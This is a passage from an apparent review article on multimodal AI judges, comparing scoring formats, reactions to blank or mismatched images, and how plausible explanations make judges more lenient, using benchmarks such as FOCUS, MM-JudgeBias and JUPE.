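| Qwen3.5 | 40.6 / 50.0 | 33.3 / 42.5 | 14.3 / 14.0 | 13.7 / 13.7 | 21.8 / 26.1 |

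On planted errors alone, pairwise comparison works much better than single scoring. Gemini missed 46.2% of image errors when it used plain single scoring and 17.7% when it compared images on named axes. Every judge missed fewer text errors with any pairwise prompt than with any single-scoring prompt. Reference-guided scoring usually fell between single scoring and the best pairwise prompts, whereas in the 2024 checklist study it caught the most errors.

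Judges handled harmless changes to images worse in pairwise comparison than in single scoring. With plain single scoring, 54.7% of these changes left Gemini's judgment of an image unaffected, but with pairwise comparison on named axes only 14.2% did. For images, harmless changes affected the verdict more often than errors did in all 16 combinations of judge and pairwise prompt. In all 16 single-scoring combinations, errors had more effect.

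### Whether to prefer pairwise comparison

Khan and colleagues advise anyone using a judge to prefer pairwise comparison with named axes. They do report that pairwise verdicts are the least stable under harmless changes, but the recommendation rests on the planted errors. They don't combine the two figures, so the averages below are an extra calculation on their data. For Gemini on images, the mean of the share of errors caught and the share of harmless changes ignored is:

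plain single scoring: (53.8% + 54.7%) / 2 = 54%

pairwise comparison on named axes: (82.3% + 14.2%) / 2 = 48%

The order of the two formats is now reversed. For text, Gemini again does better with single scoring, with a mean of 56% against 51% for pairwise comparison. GPT-5.4 still does slightly better with pairwise comparison (53% to 52%). These results are all unimpressive, and no combination of judge, format and prompt has a mean above 57% for either kind of output.

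The averages do not prove that single scoring is better, because "unaffected" may mean different things in the two formats. Some of single scoring's stability comes from its coarse 1-to-5 scale, on which two slightly different images can easily both get a 4. In pairwise comparison, a judge that finds two images equally good has to explicitly rate them as equal.

It is also not entirely clear what the pairwise figure for harmless changes counts, because the paper defines the measure only for planted errors. If Khan and colleagues used the same rule for both, "unaffected" covers every verdict except a clear choice of the original. Gemini would then have chosen the original over a harmlessly edited image 86% of the time, and over one with a real error 82% of the time. If "unaffected" means only a tie, the 86% includes cases where Gemini preferred the edited image. A judge that chose between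 the images at random and never called a tie would have a mean of 50% under the first rule and 25% under the second.

The first reading would be troubling because it suggests that judges often choose the original for reasons unrelated to the planted error, possibly because of traces of editing. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), which tests whether models notice that someone has removed an essential part from a picture, gives some reason to suspect this. A simple classifier using one small model's internal activations could distinguish edited pictures from originals fairly reliably, even at the second layer, where the model has done little processing. Yet after reasoning, the model answered correctly on only 29% of the edited pictures. A generative editor had redrawn 64% of the edited pictures, so the classifier may have detected the redrawing rather than the missing part.

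Redrawing can't fully explain the FOCUS result, because the two figures are also nearly equal for written answers, which aren't redrawn. The harmless changes may be part of the reason. They appear to be attempted errors that annotators decided should not lower the score, so some may be slightly worse than the original in ways the annotators chose to overlook. *Do Image–Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues) instead uses changes designed to be harmless, such as flipping or slightly rotating an image, and wording controls of matched length. A useful control for FOCUS would be to have the editor redraw an image without changing anything in it, then see whether judges still preferred the original.

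Khan and colleagues suggest that judges pick a winner between equally good outputs because the format forces them to choose, but the study's pairwise prompts allow a tie. If the figure counts ties, the judges seldom chose one.

Judges of plain text and of speech show similar behaviour. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave competing answers almost the same scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. When asked to compare the answers, they still picked winners, but often picked a different one when asked again. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), adding a second of silence to each end of a clip barely changed the scores given by UniSRM, a speech judge, but UniSRM strongly preferred the unpadded clip in a direct comparison. Other speech judges gave mixed results or many ties.

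Still, pairwise comparison's sensitivity is useful when one output really is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares single scores with pairwise verdicts on the same 7,000 pairs of answers. Single scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, and pairwise verdicts on only 3.9%. Pairwise judging raised the rate of correct decisions, with an allowance for ties, from 60.5% to 80.6%.

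The advice is therefore sound for some uses and risky for others. If a developer wants the better of two candidate images, an arbitrary choice between two equally good ones does no harm. The risk arises when a developer wants to know whether a new image generator is better than the old one. If both are equally accurate but the judge consistently favors some irrelevant feature of the old generator's images, the old generator will appear better, and collecting more comparisons will only make this false result look more certain.

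### Changing the prompt, the reasoning and the reference

Naming the axes in the prompt reduced missed errors in nearly every case but, as with Gemini's single scores for images, mostly by making judges react more to any change, including harmless ones. When GPT-5.4 gave single scores to written answers, naming the axes cut its misses from 44.1% to 28.2%, but the share of harmless changes that left it unaffected fell even further, from 47.8% to 28.4%. The result for Claude was similar. When GPT-5.4 compared images in pairs, naming the axes cut its misses from 31.8% to 24.4%, but the share of harmless changes that left it unaffected fell from 28.8% to 11.7%.

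A general grading guide did not reliably reduce misses. With single scoring of written answers, it raised Gemini's misses from 32.3% to 36.6% and Claude's from 41.6% to 47.6%. On images, Gemini missed 46.2% with or without the guide. The guides describe what a poor, fair or excellent output looks like overall, so they give a judge no particular reason to check details such as whether the fruit is a strawberry.

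Khan and colleagues also reran their strongest set-ups with less reasoning. For single scoring, more reasoning helped with written answers, but on images the medium setting worked best and the high setting missed many more errors. In pairwise comparison, more reasoning generally worsened results for both kinds of output. The cause is unclear because the companies do not release the models' full reasoning. With more reasoning, a judge might reverse a correct initial judgment, or it might treat a small flaw as too minor to justify a preference. Results for harmless changes at each setting would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports only the missed errors. Since the main experiments used the highest setting, the tables above may understate how many errors the pairwise judges can catch.

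As in the 2024 checklist study, the reference was the original of the damaged copy, which makes errors unusually easy to find. To make the test more realistic, Khan and colleagues generated new references, which were paraphrased answers for the text items and different-looking but correct pictures for the image items. They tried them on two judges:

| Output and judge | Errors missed with the original as reference | Errors missed with a new reference |
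|---|---|---|
| Text, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% | 18.8% |
| Text, Qwen3.5 | 21.8% | 23.1% |
| Images, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.7% | 16.5% |
| Images, Qwen3.5 | 27.8% | 17.3% |

The text results are expected, since errors are harder to spot when the wording differs throughout. The improvement on images is surprising. Khan and colleagues conclude that judges benefit from references that are correct but look different, but the scoring prompt could also explain the improvement. It reserves full marks for an image that closely matches the reference, and no candidate closely matches the new references. Judges would therefore give full marks less often, to good and bad images alike, and any score below full marks counts as catching the error. Without figures for good images scored against the new references, the results can't show whether judges became better at spotting errors or only stricter.

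### Errors that judges notice and errors they don't

A judge model may detect an error but not deduct a whole point for it. To measure how often this happens, Khan and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check the explanations accompanying the Gemini judge's scores for any mention of an error. Counting these mentions as detections improved the results only slightly. The improvement was larger for single scoring, where the judge more often described an error without changing the score, than for pairwise comparison.

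Even this small gain may be overstated, because a mention of any mistake counted, whether or not it was the planted one. So the coarse scale explains only a small part of the misses. In most cases the explanation gives no sign that the judge noticed the error, as Doddapaneni and colleagues had found for text in 2024. By contrast, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* reports that judges tend to favour the more informative of two answers even when they can tell that it conflicts with the image.

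Some categories of error were much harder to detect than others, on average across the four judges. For written answers, single scoring did worst on visual grounding and semantic interpretation, where a fluent sentence contains a wrong object, attribute or cultural detail. Pairwise comparison helped a great deal with these errors. If one answer mentions strawberries and the other raspberries, the difference shows which detail to check in the picture. In single scoring, the judge would have to check every noun.

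For images, physical plausibility was the hardest category in both single scoring and pairwise comparison. Seeing both pictures helps less here, because a judge may notice that only one trampoline sags without working out which is right. Scene coherence was the easiest, probably because faults such as a cartoon bridge in a realistic forest are obvious. Text rendering was unexpectedly difficult with a reference, even though the reference showed the correct spelling. Judges may recognize a word by its general shape without comparing each letter, or they may notice one wrong letter and still give full marks.

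This ranking depends on how subtle the errors in each category were. The prompts asked for faults that are easy to miss, but a swapped letter and a missing signboard are not equally hard to see, and there is no common scale to adjust for the difference. Planted errors may also differ from those that image generators make on their own. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for judges of AI assistance to visually impaired people, also relies on planted failures and acknowledges that natural ones may be subtler, more varied and more entangled with each other. For example, a generator that gets a shadow wrong may well get the reflection wrong too, and FOCUS does not test how a judge handles both at once.

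### Gemini as author and judge

Gemini models produced the good outputs, devised the errors and made the damaged copies. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the best judge overall. With pairwise comparison on named axes, it missed 17.7% of the errors in images, while the other three judges missed 23.6% to 25.9%. The use of Gemini models to build the test may have given it an advantage.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that every multimodal judge in its experiments was biased towards its own image captions, and that the bias was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier model. Such a bias can't directly explain the results in FOCUS, because both outputs in every pair come from Gemini models. Harmless changes also don't sway Gemini more than the other judges, as they should if it preferred its own first draft to any edited copy. On images, with named axes, 14.2% of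 harmless changes left Gemini's pairwise verdict unaffected, compared with 11.4% to 19.0% for the other judges.

How the text items were made is a more serious problem. Each good answer is Gemini 3.1 Pro's own description of a picture, and people reviewed it for correctness, so the items that pass are mostly ones where Gemini interpreted the picture correctly. When Gemini later judges whether the fruit is strawberries or raspberries, it has usually described that picture correctly before. GPT-5.4 or Claude may misinterpret some of those pictures, and there is no matching set that they interpreted correctly and Gemini did not.

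Human checking helps create this advantage, because the reviewers keep the answers that Gemini got right. The checking does establish that a planted error is present and deserves a lower score, so Gemini can't do well simply by agreeing with its own mistaken idea of an error. But it doesn't show whether the collection of errors suits one judge better than another.

Gemini's part in choosing the errors could also have worked against it. For many edits, it wrote a note on why the error would be easy to miss. If it based these notes on its own weaknesses, the benchmark would be harder for Gemini than for other judges. In any case, Gemini's lead is uneven. In plain pairwise comparisons of images, Gemini missed 31.5% of errors and GPT-5.4 missed 31.8%. When judges scored texts one at a time on named axes, Claude did better than Gemini.

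Evidence from another grading task suggests caution about the ranking. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how language models respond to child-safety risks, used three frontier models as judges and found no strong tendency for them to favour their own model families. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, when used as the only judge, was the least stable of the three and agreed least with human annotators. The task was text-only, so this result does not contradict Gemini's results on images. A version of FOCUS with outputs and errors from another company's models would show how much of Gemini's lead comes from its ability as a judge.

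## Missing and mismatched inputs

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) keeps an answer word for word and changes the image or question that the judge has to check it against, whereas Khan and colleagues damaged the output and left the judge's other inputs alone. If the image is removed, nothing supports an answer about it, so a judge that checks the answer against the image should lower its score. The benchmark dates from April 2026, and the judges it covers, such as Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, now have successors.

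### Keeping the answer and changing the inputs

The benchmark has 1,804 samples. Its images come from 29 existing benchmarks and include photographs, charts, tables, app screens and exam problems. Most existing questions were too easy, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three new ones for each image and ranked them. Twelve human annotators then chose the best and rejected any that a reader could answer without the image. The answers vary in quality because three models of differing strength wrote them.

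A judge scores an answer from 1 to 10 with the original inputs, then scores the same answer after one of nine changes to those inputs, which the paper calls bias types. Each type has about 200 samples. Five remove or contradict something the judge needs: they use a black image, an empty question, both at once, an unrelated question, or an unrelated image. The other four, which should not affect the score, add a caption to the question, add an unrelated image to a text-only question, transform the image (for example by flipping it or changing its colours), or print words from the question on the image.

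In one sample, the picture shows numbered squares along a spiral. The question asks for the sum of the numbers, restarting from zero after every 5. The answer being scored is 6, on the grounds that only 1, 2 and 3 come after the last 5. GPT-5.1 gave this answer 10 out of 10. With a black image in place of the picture, it gave 10 again and wrote that the spiral showed only 1, 2 and 3 after the last 5.

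### Measuring sensitivity and stability

Lee, Park and Im use one measure for the five disruptive changes and another for the four harmless ones. In both, y is the judge's original score, ŷ is its score after the change, and S is the maximum score, here 10.

Bias-Deviation = average of (y − ŷ)₊ / (y − 1)

The small plus sign means a rise counts as zero, so Bias-Deviation is the fall in score as a share of the largest fall possible. A fall from 9 to 3 gives 6/8 = 0.75. The metric excludes answers that originally scored 1, because their score can't fall. High values are good, since they mean the judge reacted to the missing or contradictory input.

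Bias-Conformity = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, S − y)

This measures stability, and again high values are good. The denominator is the largest possible change in either direction. A fall from 9 to 8 gives 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

A judge that gives every answer an 8 gets a perfect Bias-Conformity of 1 and a Bias-Deviation of 0, because its score never changes. The benchmark's overall score is the mean over nine types, four of which use Bias-Conformity, so this judge would get 4/9, or 0.44. The lowest overall score of any real judge is 0.54, only 0.10 higher.

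Even a judge that picked each score at random from 1 to 10 would have an expected Bias-Deviation of about 0.30, because falls in score raise the metric but rises don't lower it. Real judges are much steadier than that, but noise can still make them look a little more sensitive than they are.

Neither formula includes a correct score, so the benchmark tests whether a judge's score depends on the inputs, as a good judge's must, but not whether the score is right. A judge that wrongly gives a poor answer 9, then gives it 3 without the image, does as well as one whose first score was right.

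### Which changes judges notice

Lee, Park and Im tested four of the 26 models both with and without reasoning, which makes 30 set-ups. The table gives the mean over all 30 and the results for three models with reasoning on, one each from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The first five rows show Bias-Deviation and the next four show Bias-Conformity.

| Change | Mean | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
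|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.287 | 0.912 | 0.680 | 0.192 |
| Empty question | 0.317 | 0.278 | 0.589 | 0.211 |
| Black image and empty question | 0.547 | 0.988 | 0.917 | 0.200 |
| Unrelated question | 0.976 | 0.982 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Unrelated image | 0.516 | 0.955 | 0.959 | 0.296 |
| Caption added | 0.856 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Image added to text-only question | 0.905 | 0.947 | 0.925 | 0.961 |
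| Image transformed | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.867 |
| Words printed on image | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.903 | 0.908 |
| Overall | 0.679 | 0.869 | 0.858 | 0.616 |

Nearly every judge reacted strongly to an unrelated question, but this is the easiest test because the text alone reveals the mismatch. For example, the question might ask about the victims listed in a table while the answer is about blue crabs.

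An unrelated image is harder to catch because the judge has to compare the text with the image. In one sample, the answer adds up budget figures from a financial report, but the replacement image shows elephants in water. Qwen3-VL-30B mentioned the elephants but wrote that they did not affect the task, which was to grade how well the answer followed the instruction. The grading prompt partly supports that reading, because it includes an instruction to score "strictly" on how well the answer follows the instruction but none to check the answer against the image. Some of the failures may therefore come from the prompt.

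Judges reacted even less to a black image than to a wrong one. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, offer a possible reason. They had Qwen3-VL-30B compare pairs of outputs with the right images, with images from other samples, or with a grey square, and checked whether its preference changed when the outputs were swapped. Its preference changed most often with the wrong images. They suggest that a model given the wrong image describes it accurately, so the description conflicts with the answers, while a model given a blank image invents a description that may happen to fit them.

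Models readily describe images they haven't been given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about pictures without supplying any. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, and instructions typical of benchmark tests raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. This tendency can't fully explain the judges' results, because Gemini 3 Pro also showed it in *Mirage*, yet as a judge it sharply lowered its scores for black images. A black image may be easier to notice than a missing one.

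The empty-question results are the hardest to interpret because an answer can practically restate the question. One answer states that the tag on the shirt with white text on a black background shows size M, and a judge that can see the shirt can still check this. Gemini 3 Pro's results fit this explanation. It lowered its scores only modestly when the question was missing (0.278), but almost as far as possible when the image was missing too (0.988).

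### What a blank image can and cannot reveal

A judge can agree with people fairly often without using the image if the text gives away which answer is better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* tested six judges on pairs of answers with and without the image. On the pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. On VL-RewardBench, the image added at most four points for any judge. An ordinary accuracy score may therefore barely drop when the image is missing, even though judges do use images. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), a blank image made it harder for judges to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition.

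A strong reaction to a blank image shows only that the judge detected that something was missing. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) found that four proprietary judges changed their verdict in 77% of cases when the image was blank but in only 57% when it was the wrong image. Four open models changed theirs less often for the blank image (24%) than for the wrong one (41%). Two of the proprietary judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also appear in MM-JudgeBias, where the wrong image affected both more than the black one did. The first study counts any change of verdict, while MM-JudgeBias measures how far the score falls, so the pattern seems to depend partly on the test.

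In a more demanding test, researchers edit the picture so that a false statement about it becomes true, then check whether the judge's verdict changes to match. A poor result is ambiguous here too, because the judge may ignore images in general or may only have missed this edit. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore add a second test on the unedited image, where the judge must score a correct explanation above one with a planted visual error. On 22 science questions, Llama 3.2 Vision passed the second test every time, although its verdict never changed to match the edited picture. The first test alone would have suggested that it ignored images. Part of the discrepancy arose because the pass-or-fail cut-off hid some changes in its scores.

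### Changes that may not be harmless

Flipping or recolouring a picture changed GPT-5 mini's scores about as much as removing it, which is easy to miss when reading the two measures side by side in the results table. Its Bias-Conformity on transformed images was 0.877, so its scores moved by about 12% of the possible range. Its Bias-Deviation for black images was 0.112, so removing the picture lowered its scores by about 11%. The comparison is rough because one measure counts score increases and the other doesn't. GPT-5 mini's scores also varied between identical runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so some of this movement wasn't caused by the changes to the images.

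Some of the changes could also justify a different score. The transformations include mirroring an image and turning it upside down. One question treats the bottom-left dot of a grid as the origin and asks for the slope of a line, and mirroring the image changes that slope. In the paper's illustration of an added caption, the image is a table of singers and their vocal ranges, but the caption describes a bald man eating in a café. Either the illustration is wrong, or some samples have captions that don't match their images and a judge would have good reason to change its score.

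An accurate caption may also hurt performance. *MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight decision models, including Jev. Adding a true statement about the image lowered accuracy for five of the eight, and by 3.4 points on average across all eight. The statement corrected some wrong answers but made a larger number of correct answers wrong.

The mere presence of an image can also change a judge's labels. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) had 13 judges label whether a phrase such as "kicked the bucket" was literal or figurative in a given sentence, and told them to ignore any picture. Adding a picture that matched the sentence's meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and one with the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Most of the labels that differed between the two pictures did not move towards the meaning shown, and overall agreement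 with people stayed about the same.

Lee, Park and Im found something similar when they added images to text-only questions. A blank image affected GPT-5 mini's scores as much as an unrelated photograph did, with a Bias-Conformity of 0.948 for each. The photograph affected two other judges' scores slightly more than the blank image did.

### Reasoning, size and specialised judges

Reasoning before scoring usually helped. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's overall score from 0.815 to 0.858 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 0.670 to 0.747. Much of Flash-Lite's gain came on tests with missing inputs, where its sensitivity to black images rose from 0.113 to 0.391. Qwen3-VL-8B was the exception, as its reasoning version scored lower than its ordinary version (0.655 versus 0.738).

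Differences between companies' models were often larger than the effect of reasoning. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.675 and 0.616 at high reasoning effort, below Claude Haiku 4.5 with no reasoning (0.706). Lee, Park and Im suggest that how a company trains its models affects these scores, even when general ability is similar.

Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters did slightly better overall than the version with 7 billion (0.566 against 0.539), but reacted less to black images (0.082 against 0.141).

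Two families in the test, Prometheus-Vision and LLaVA-Critic, were trained specifically as judges and scored between 0.540 and 0.647. Lee, Park and Im consider this better than expected from the older models these judges were built on, though those models were not in the test. The larger LLaVA-Critic did worse than the smaller one because it reacted much less to an unrelated image (0.250 against 0.452), even though it had the highest stability of any judge on three of the four harmless changes. Its scores varied little between answers, which makes it more like the judge that gives everything an 8.

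### Whether the altered inputs can be judged at all

A judge that receives an answer, a black image and no question may have nothing to evaluate. If it has to return a number, that number may be weak evidence of how it would behave if it could decline. Lee, Park and Im tested this by letting three judges write "N/A" when they could not properly evaluate an answer, and excluded those cases from the calculation.

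Overall, GPT-5 mini declined 17% of the time, Qwen3-VL-8B 26% and LLaVA-Critic-7B 6.5%. The overall scores fell only a little, for example from 0.612 to 0.595 for GPT-5 mini. Lee, Park and Im conclude that their method is sound. But these averages include the four harmless changes, where the judges almost never declined. For the other five, the share of cases in which each judge declined varies enormously:

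| Change | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 9% | 16% | 5% |
| Empty question | 52% | 51% | 4% |
| Black image and empty question | 87% | 96% | 20% |
| Unrelated question | 0% | 23% | 19% |
| Unrelated image | 4% | 45% | 9% |

Leaving out the declined cases also makes a judge look worse than it is, because declining is a sensible response to missing evidence. A fairer calculation might treat each "N/A" as a full reaction, worth 1, and combine it with the Bias-Deviation of the remaining cases. For GPT-5 mini, this gives roughly:

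black image and empty question: 0.873 + 0.127 × 0.148 = 0.89

black image only: 0.088 + 0.912 × 0.123 = 0.20

When GPT-5 mini had to give a number, the corresponding figures were 0.34 and 0.11. So the objection largely holds when both inputs are missing. GPT-5 mini could detect that it had nothing to judge, but the original test gave it no way to report this. The objection explains much less of the failure with black images, where GPT-5 mini still scored 91% of the answers, mostly about as highly as before. A question and a fluent answer may lead the judge to overlook the missing picture. LLaVA-Critic rarely declined even with both inputs missing, so offering the option to decline is not enough for every judge.

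Training can make models decline more often when an image is missing or wrong, but it can also make them decline when the image is right. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on questions paired with the right image, a blank one or a wrong one. These models answer questions rather than judge answers, but the same problem arises with judges. When the image was blank or wrong, the models gave unsupported answers to 45–88% of questions before training and 3–18% afterwards. However, one model then also declined 3.5–25% of questions that had the right image, depending on the training run. A judge that did the same would refuse to grade many samples with the right image.

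### Prompts that make the judge check each input

If the original prompt encourages judges to overlook the image, a better prompt should help. Lee, Park and Im tried two new prompts. The first tells the judge to examine the image, the question and the answer before writing anything. The second tells the judge to break the question into separate requirements and decide which depend on the image, then check the image and the answer against each requirement, and only then give a score.

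| Judge | Original prompt | Told to examine every input | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.612 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.653 |

A prompt that only described what each score from 1 to 10 means had little effect, so the gains don't come simply from longer instructions. The three steps more than tripled GPT-5 mini's sensitivity to black images, from 0.111 to 0.372, and doubled its sensitivity to unrelated images, from 0.183 to 0.399. Its average stability under harmless changes fell only from 0.916 to 0.889. The steps therefore made it react much more to black and unrelated images but only slightly more to harmless changes, whereas naming the aspects of an image in FOCUS mostly made judges react more to everything. Two of GPT-5 mini's sensitivity scores fell, from 0.995 to 0.852 for an unrelated question and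 from 0.222 to 0.186 for an empty one. Its sensitivity to black images, at 0.372, is still far below the 0.912 that Gemini 3 Pro achieved with the original prompt.

Similar prompts give modest gains on ordinary judging tasks. Kumar, Feng and Tang prompted Qwen3-VL-30B to describe the images, list the claims in each answer, and check those claims against its description before scoring. Without extra training, this raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning problems. Each test had 500 samples, so the second gain is only eight or nine more correct verdicts and could be due to chance.

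Li and colleagues tested a simpler instruction, to look at the image first, on tasks that included a false statement about the image. The decision models rejected 86% of the false statements when asked about them directly, but gave wrong answers 26.4% of the time when the same statements were included in a task. The instruction reduced this to 20.0%. Most of the improvement came from statements the models had rejected when asked directly, so the instruction seems to have helped them use what they could already detect in the image. Even for those statements, the error rate only fell from 21.5% to 14.7%.

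## Right and wrong answers with convincing explanations

A model usually gives an explanation with its answer, and the judge reads both. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, from October 2026, measures how the explanation affects the verdict. Its benchmark, JUPE, keeps the image, question and answer the same and only adds or removes an explanation, so a consistent change in a judge's verdicts must come from the explanation.

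### The same answer with and without an explanation

The researchers took questions from six existing datasets of medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to describe things that aren't there. They dropped every question that GPT-5.4 got wrong with extended reasoning or flagged as ambiguous or mislabelled. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, then answered 180 of the remaining questions, getting 84 right and 96 wrong, so the set is nearly balanced and its wrong answers are real model mistakes. Four people checked a sample of 59 usable items and, by majority vote, found the answer key correct in 93%, so a few of the "wrong" answers may be right. Errors in the key affect the absolute rates more than the comparison, because the benchmark compares each answer with itself.

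One chart question asks which country had the second-lowest GDP per person at the end of the period. The answer given is Ethiopia, and the explanation is that Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's ends just above it. This would sound just as convincing if the second-lowest line belonged to another country, so the judge has to look at the chart. The judge gets no reference answer and chooses one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", which the researchers then reduce to reject or accept.

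Six of the 14 judges are proprietary: three Gemini 3 models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Luna. The other eight are open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. All the proprietary models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and their makers have since released stronger models.

Two rates describe each judge. The correct rejection rate (CRR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The false rejection rate, which the paper abbreviates as IRR, for "incorrect rejection rate", is the share of right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge would have a CRR of 100% and an IRR of 0%. These are the averages for the 14 judges:

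| Explanation | CRR | IRR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification, written after the answer | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, written with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges accepted most of the wrong answers even without an explanation, and more with one. On average, deliberately persuasive explanations had no more effect than ordinary ones, so an explanation can mislead a judge even when nobody intends it to.

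Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Balanced accuracy fell by only about one point with an ordinary justification. The effect on a model's measured performance is much larger. If a model got half its answers right, judges with these average acceptance rates would accept 67% of its answers without explanations and 79% with ordinary justifications. A model that gives explanations could therefore score higher than an equally accurate model that doesn't.

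Two controls help show what causes the change. Adding a generic paragraph that could accompany any answer made the judges slightly stricter. Attaching an explanation from a different question made them much stricter, and the average IRR rose to 54%. The prompt asked only whether the final answer was correct, so rejecting a right answer because of an unrelated explanation is also a mistake. Text seems to make judges more lenient only when it supports the particular answer.

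A judge accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" once they came with a plausible explanation. It accepted 10% when they came with the generic paragraph instead, which gives a rough idea of how many verdicts would change without a plausible explanation.

### Leniency and the ability to tell answers apart

A lower CRR can mean that a judge has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or only that it has become more likely to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these two explanations. It assumes that each answer seems wrong to the judge to some degree, and that the judge rejects answers that seem wrong enough. The degree of seeming wrongness follows a bell curve for right answers and another of the same width, but with a higher average, for wrong answers.

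Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, describes where the judge sets its threshold for rejecting an answer:

d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½[z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point that has that percentage of the area under the standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(10%) is about −1.28. If d′ is 0, the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If c is 0, the threshold lies halfway between the two curves, and a negative c means the judge is lenient.

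Suppose a judge has a CRR of 60% and an IRR of 10% when answers come without explanations:

d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53

c = ½[0.25 + (−1.28)] ≈ −0.51

With explanations, its CRR falls to 40% and its IRR to about 3.7%. Since z(40%) is −0.25 and z(3.7%) is −1.79:

d′ = −0.25 − (−1.79) ≈ 1.53

c = ½[−0.25 + (−1.79)] = −1.02

The judge now misses 60% of the wrong answers instead of 40%, but d′ is the same, so it can tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before and has only become more lenient. Balanced accuracy would have fallen from 75% to 68% without showing whether the judge had become more lenient or worse at telling the answers apart.

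The 14 judges mostly show this pattern. On average, c fell by 0.39 with an ordinary justification, 0.45 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.39 with a persuasive argument, and it fell for 12 of the 14 judges. The average change in d′ was between +0.04 and +0.09, too small to distinguish from no change. The averages conceal large differences, as these results for an ordinary justification show:

| Judge | CRR without → with | IRR without → with | Change in c | Change in d′ |
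|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% → 67.7% | 9.5% → 10.7% | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% → 27.1% | 9.5% → 8.3% | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% → 38.5% | 22.6% → 16.7% | +0.04 | +0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6% → 17.7% | 20.7% → 4.8% | −0.77 | +0.16 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7% → 10.4% | 19.0% → 4.8% | −0.92 | −0.26 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 40.6% → 30.2% | 33.3% → 17.9% | −0.39 | +0.21 |

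Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were the only judges that did not become more lenient. Gemini's threshold moved by almost the same amount with the generic paragraph as with the explanation, so the explanation's content seems to have made little difference. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it started with a d′ of only about 0.17, and more than half of its gain also appeared with the generic paragraph.

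The evidence for greater leniency is much stronger than the evidence that discriminability stayed the same. For an ordinary justification, the 95% confidence interval for the average change in d′ runs from −0.16 to +0.26. The judges' average d′ without an explanation is about 0.6, so the data are compatible with a drop of about a quarter or a rise of more than a third.

A second, balanced set pairs each of 120 questions about everyday scenes once with the right object and once with a wrong one, and people checked all 240 items. Adding an ordinary justification lowered the average CRR of twelve judges from 73.0% to 57.5% and their average IRR from 13.7% to 4.0%. These averages give a d′ of about 1.7 without the justification and 1.9 with it, while c falls from −0.24 to −0.78. The open models lost 20 points of CRR on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna lost at most about four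 points each, so stronger judges may be much less vulnerable.

In JUPE, both right and wrong answers come with explanations, so the presence of an explanation isn't evidence that an answer is correct, though in other settings it can be reasonable to trust an answer more when good reasons support it. The judges were too lenient even without explanations. In the main set, 53% of the answers are wrong, but the judges rejected only about a third of all answers when they saw no explanations and 22% when they saw ordinary justifications.

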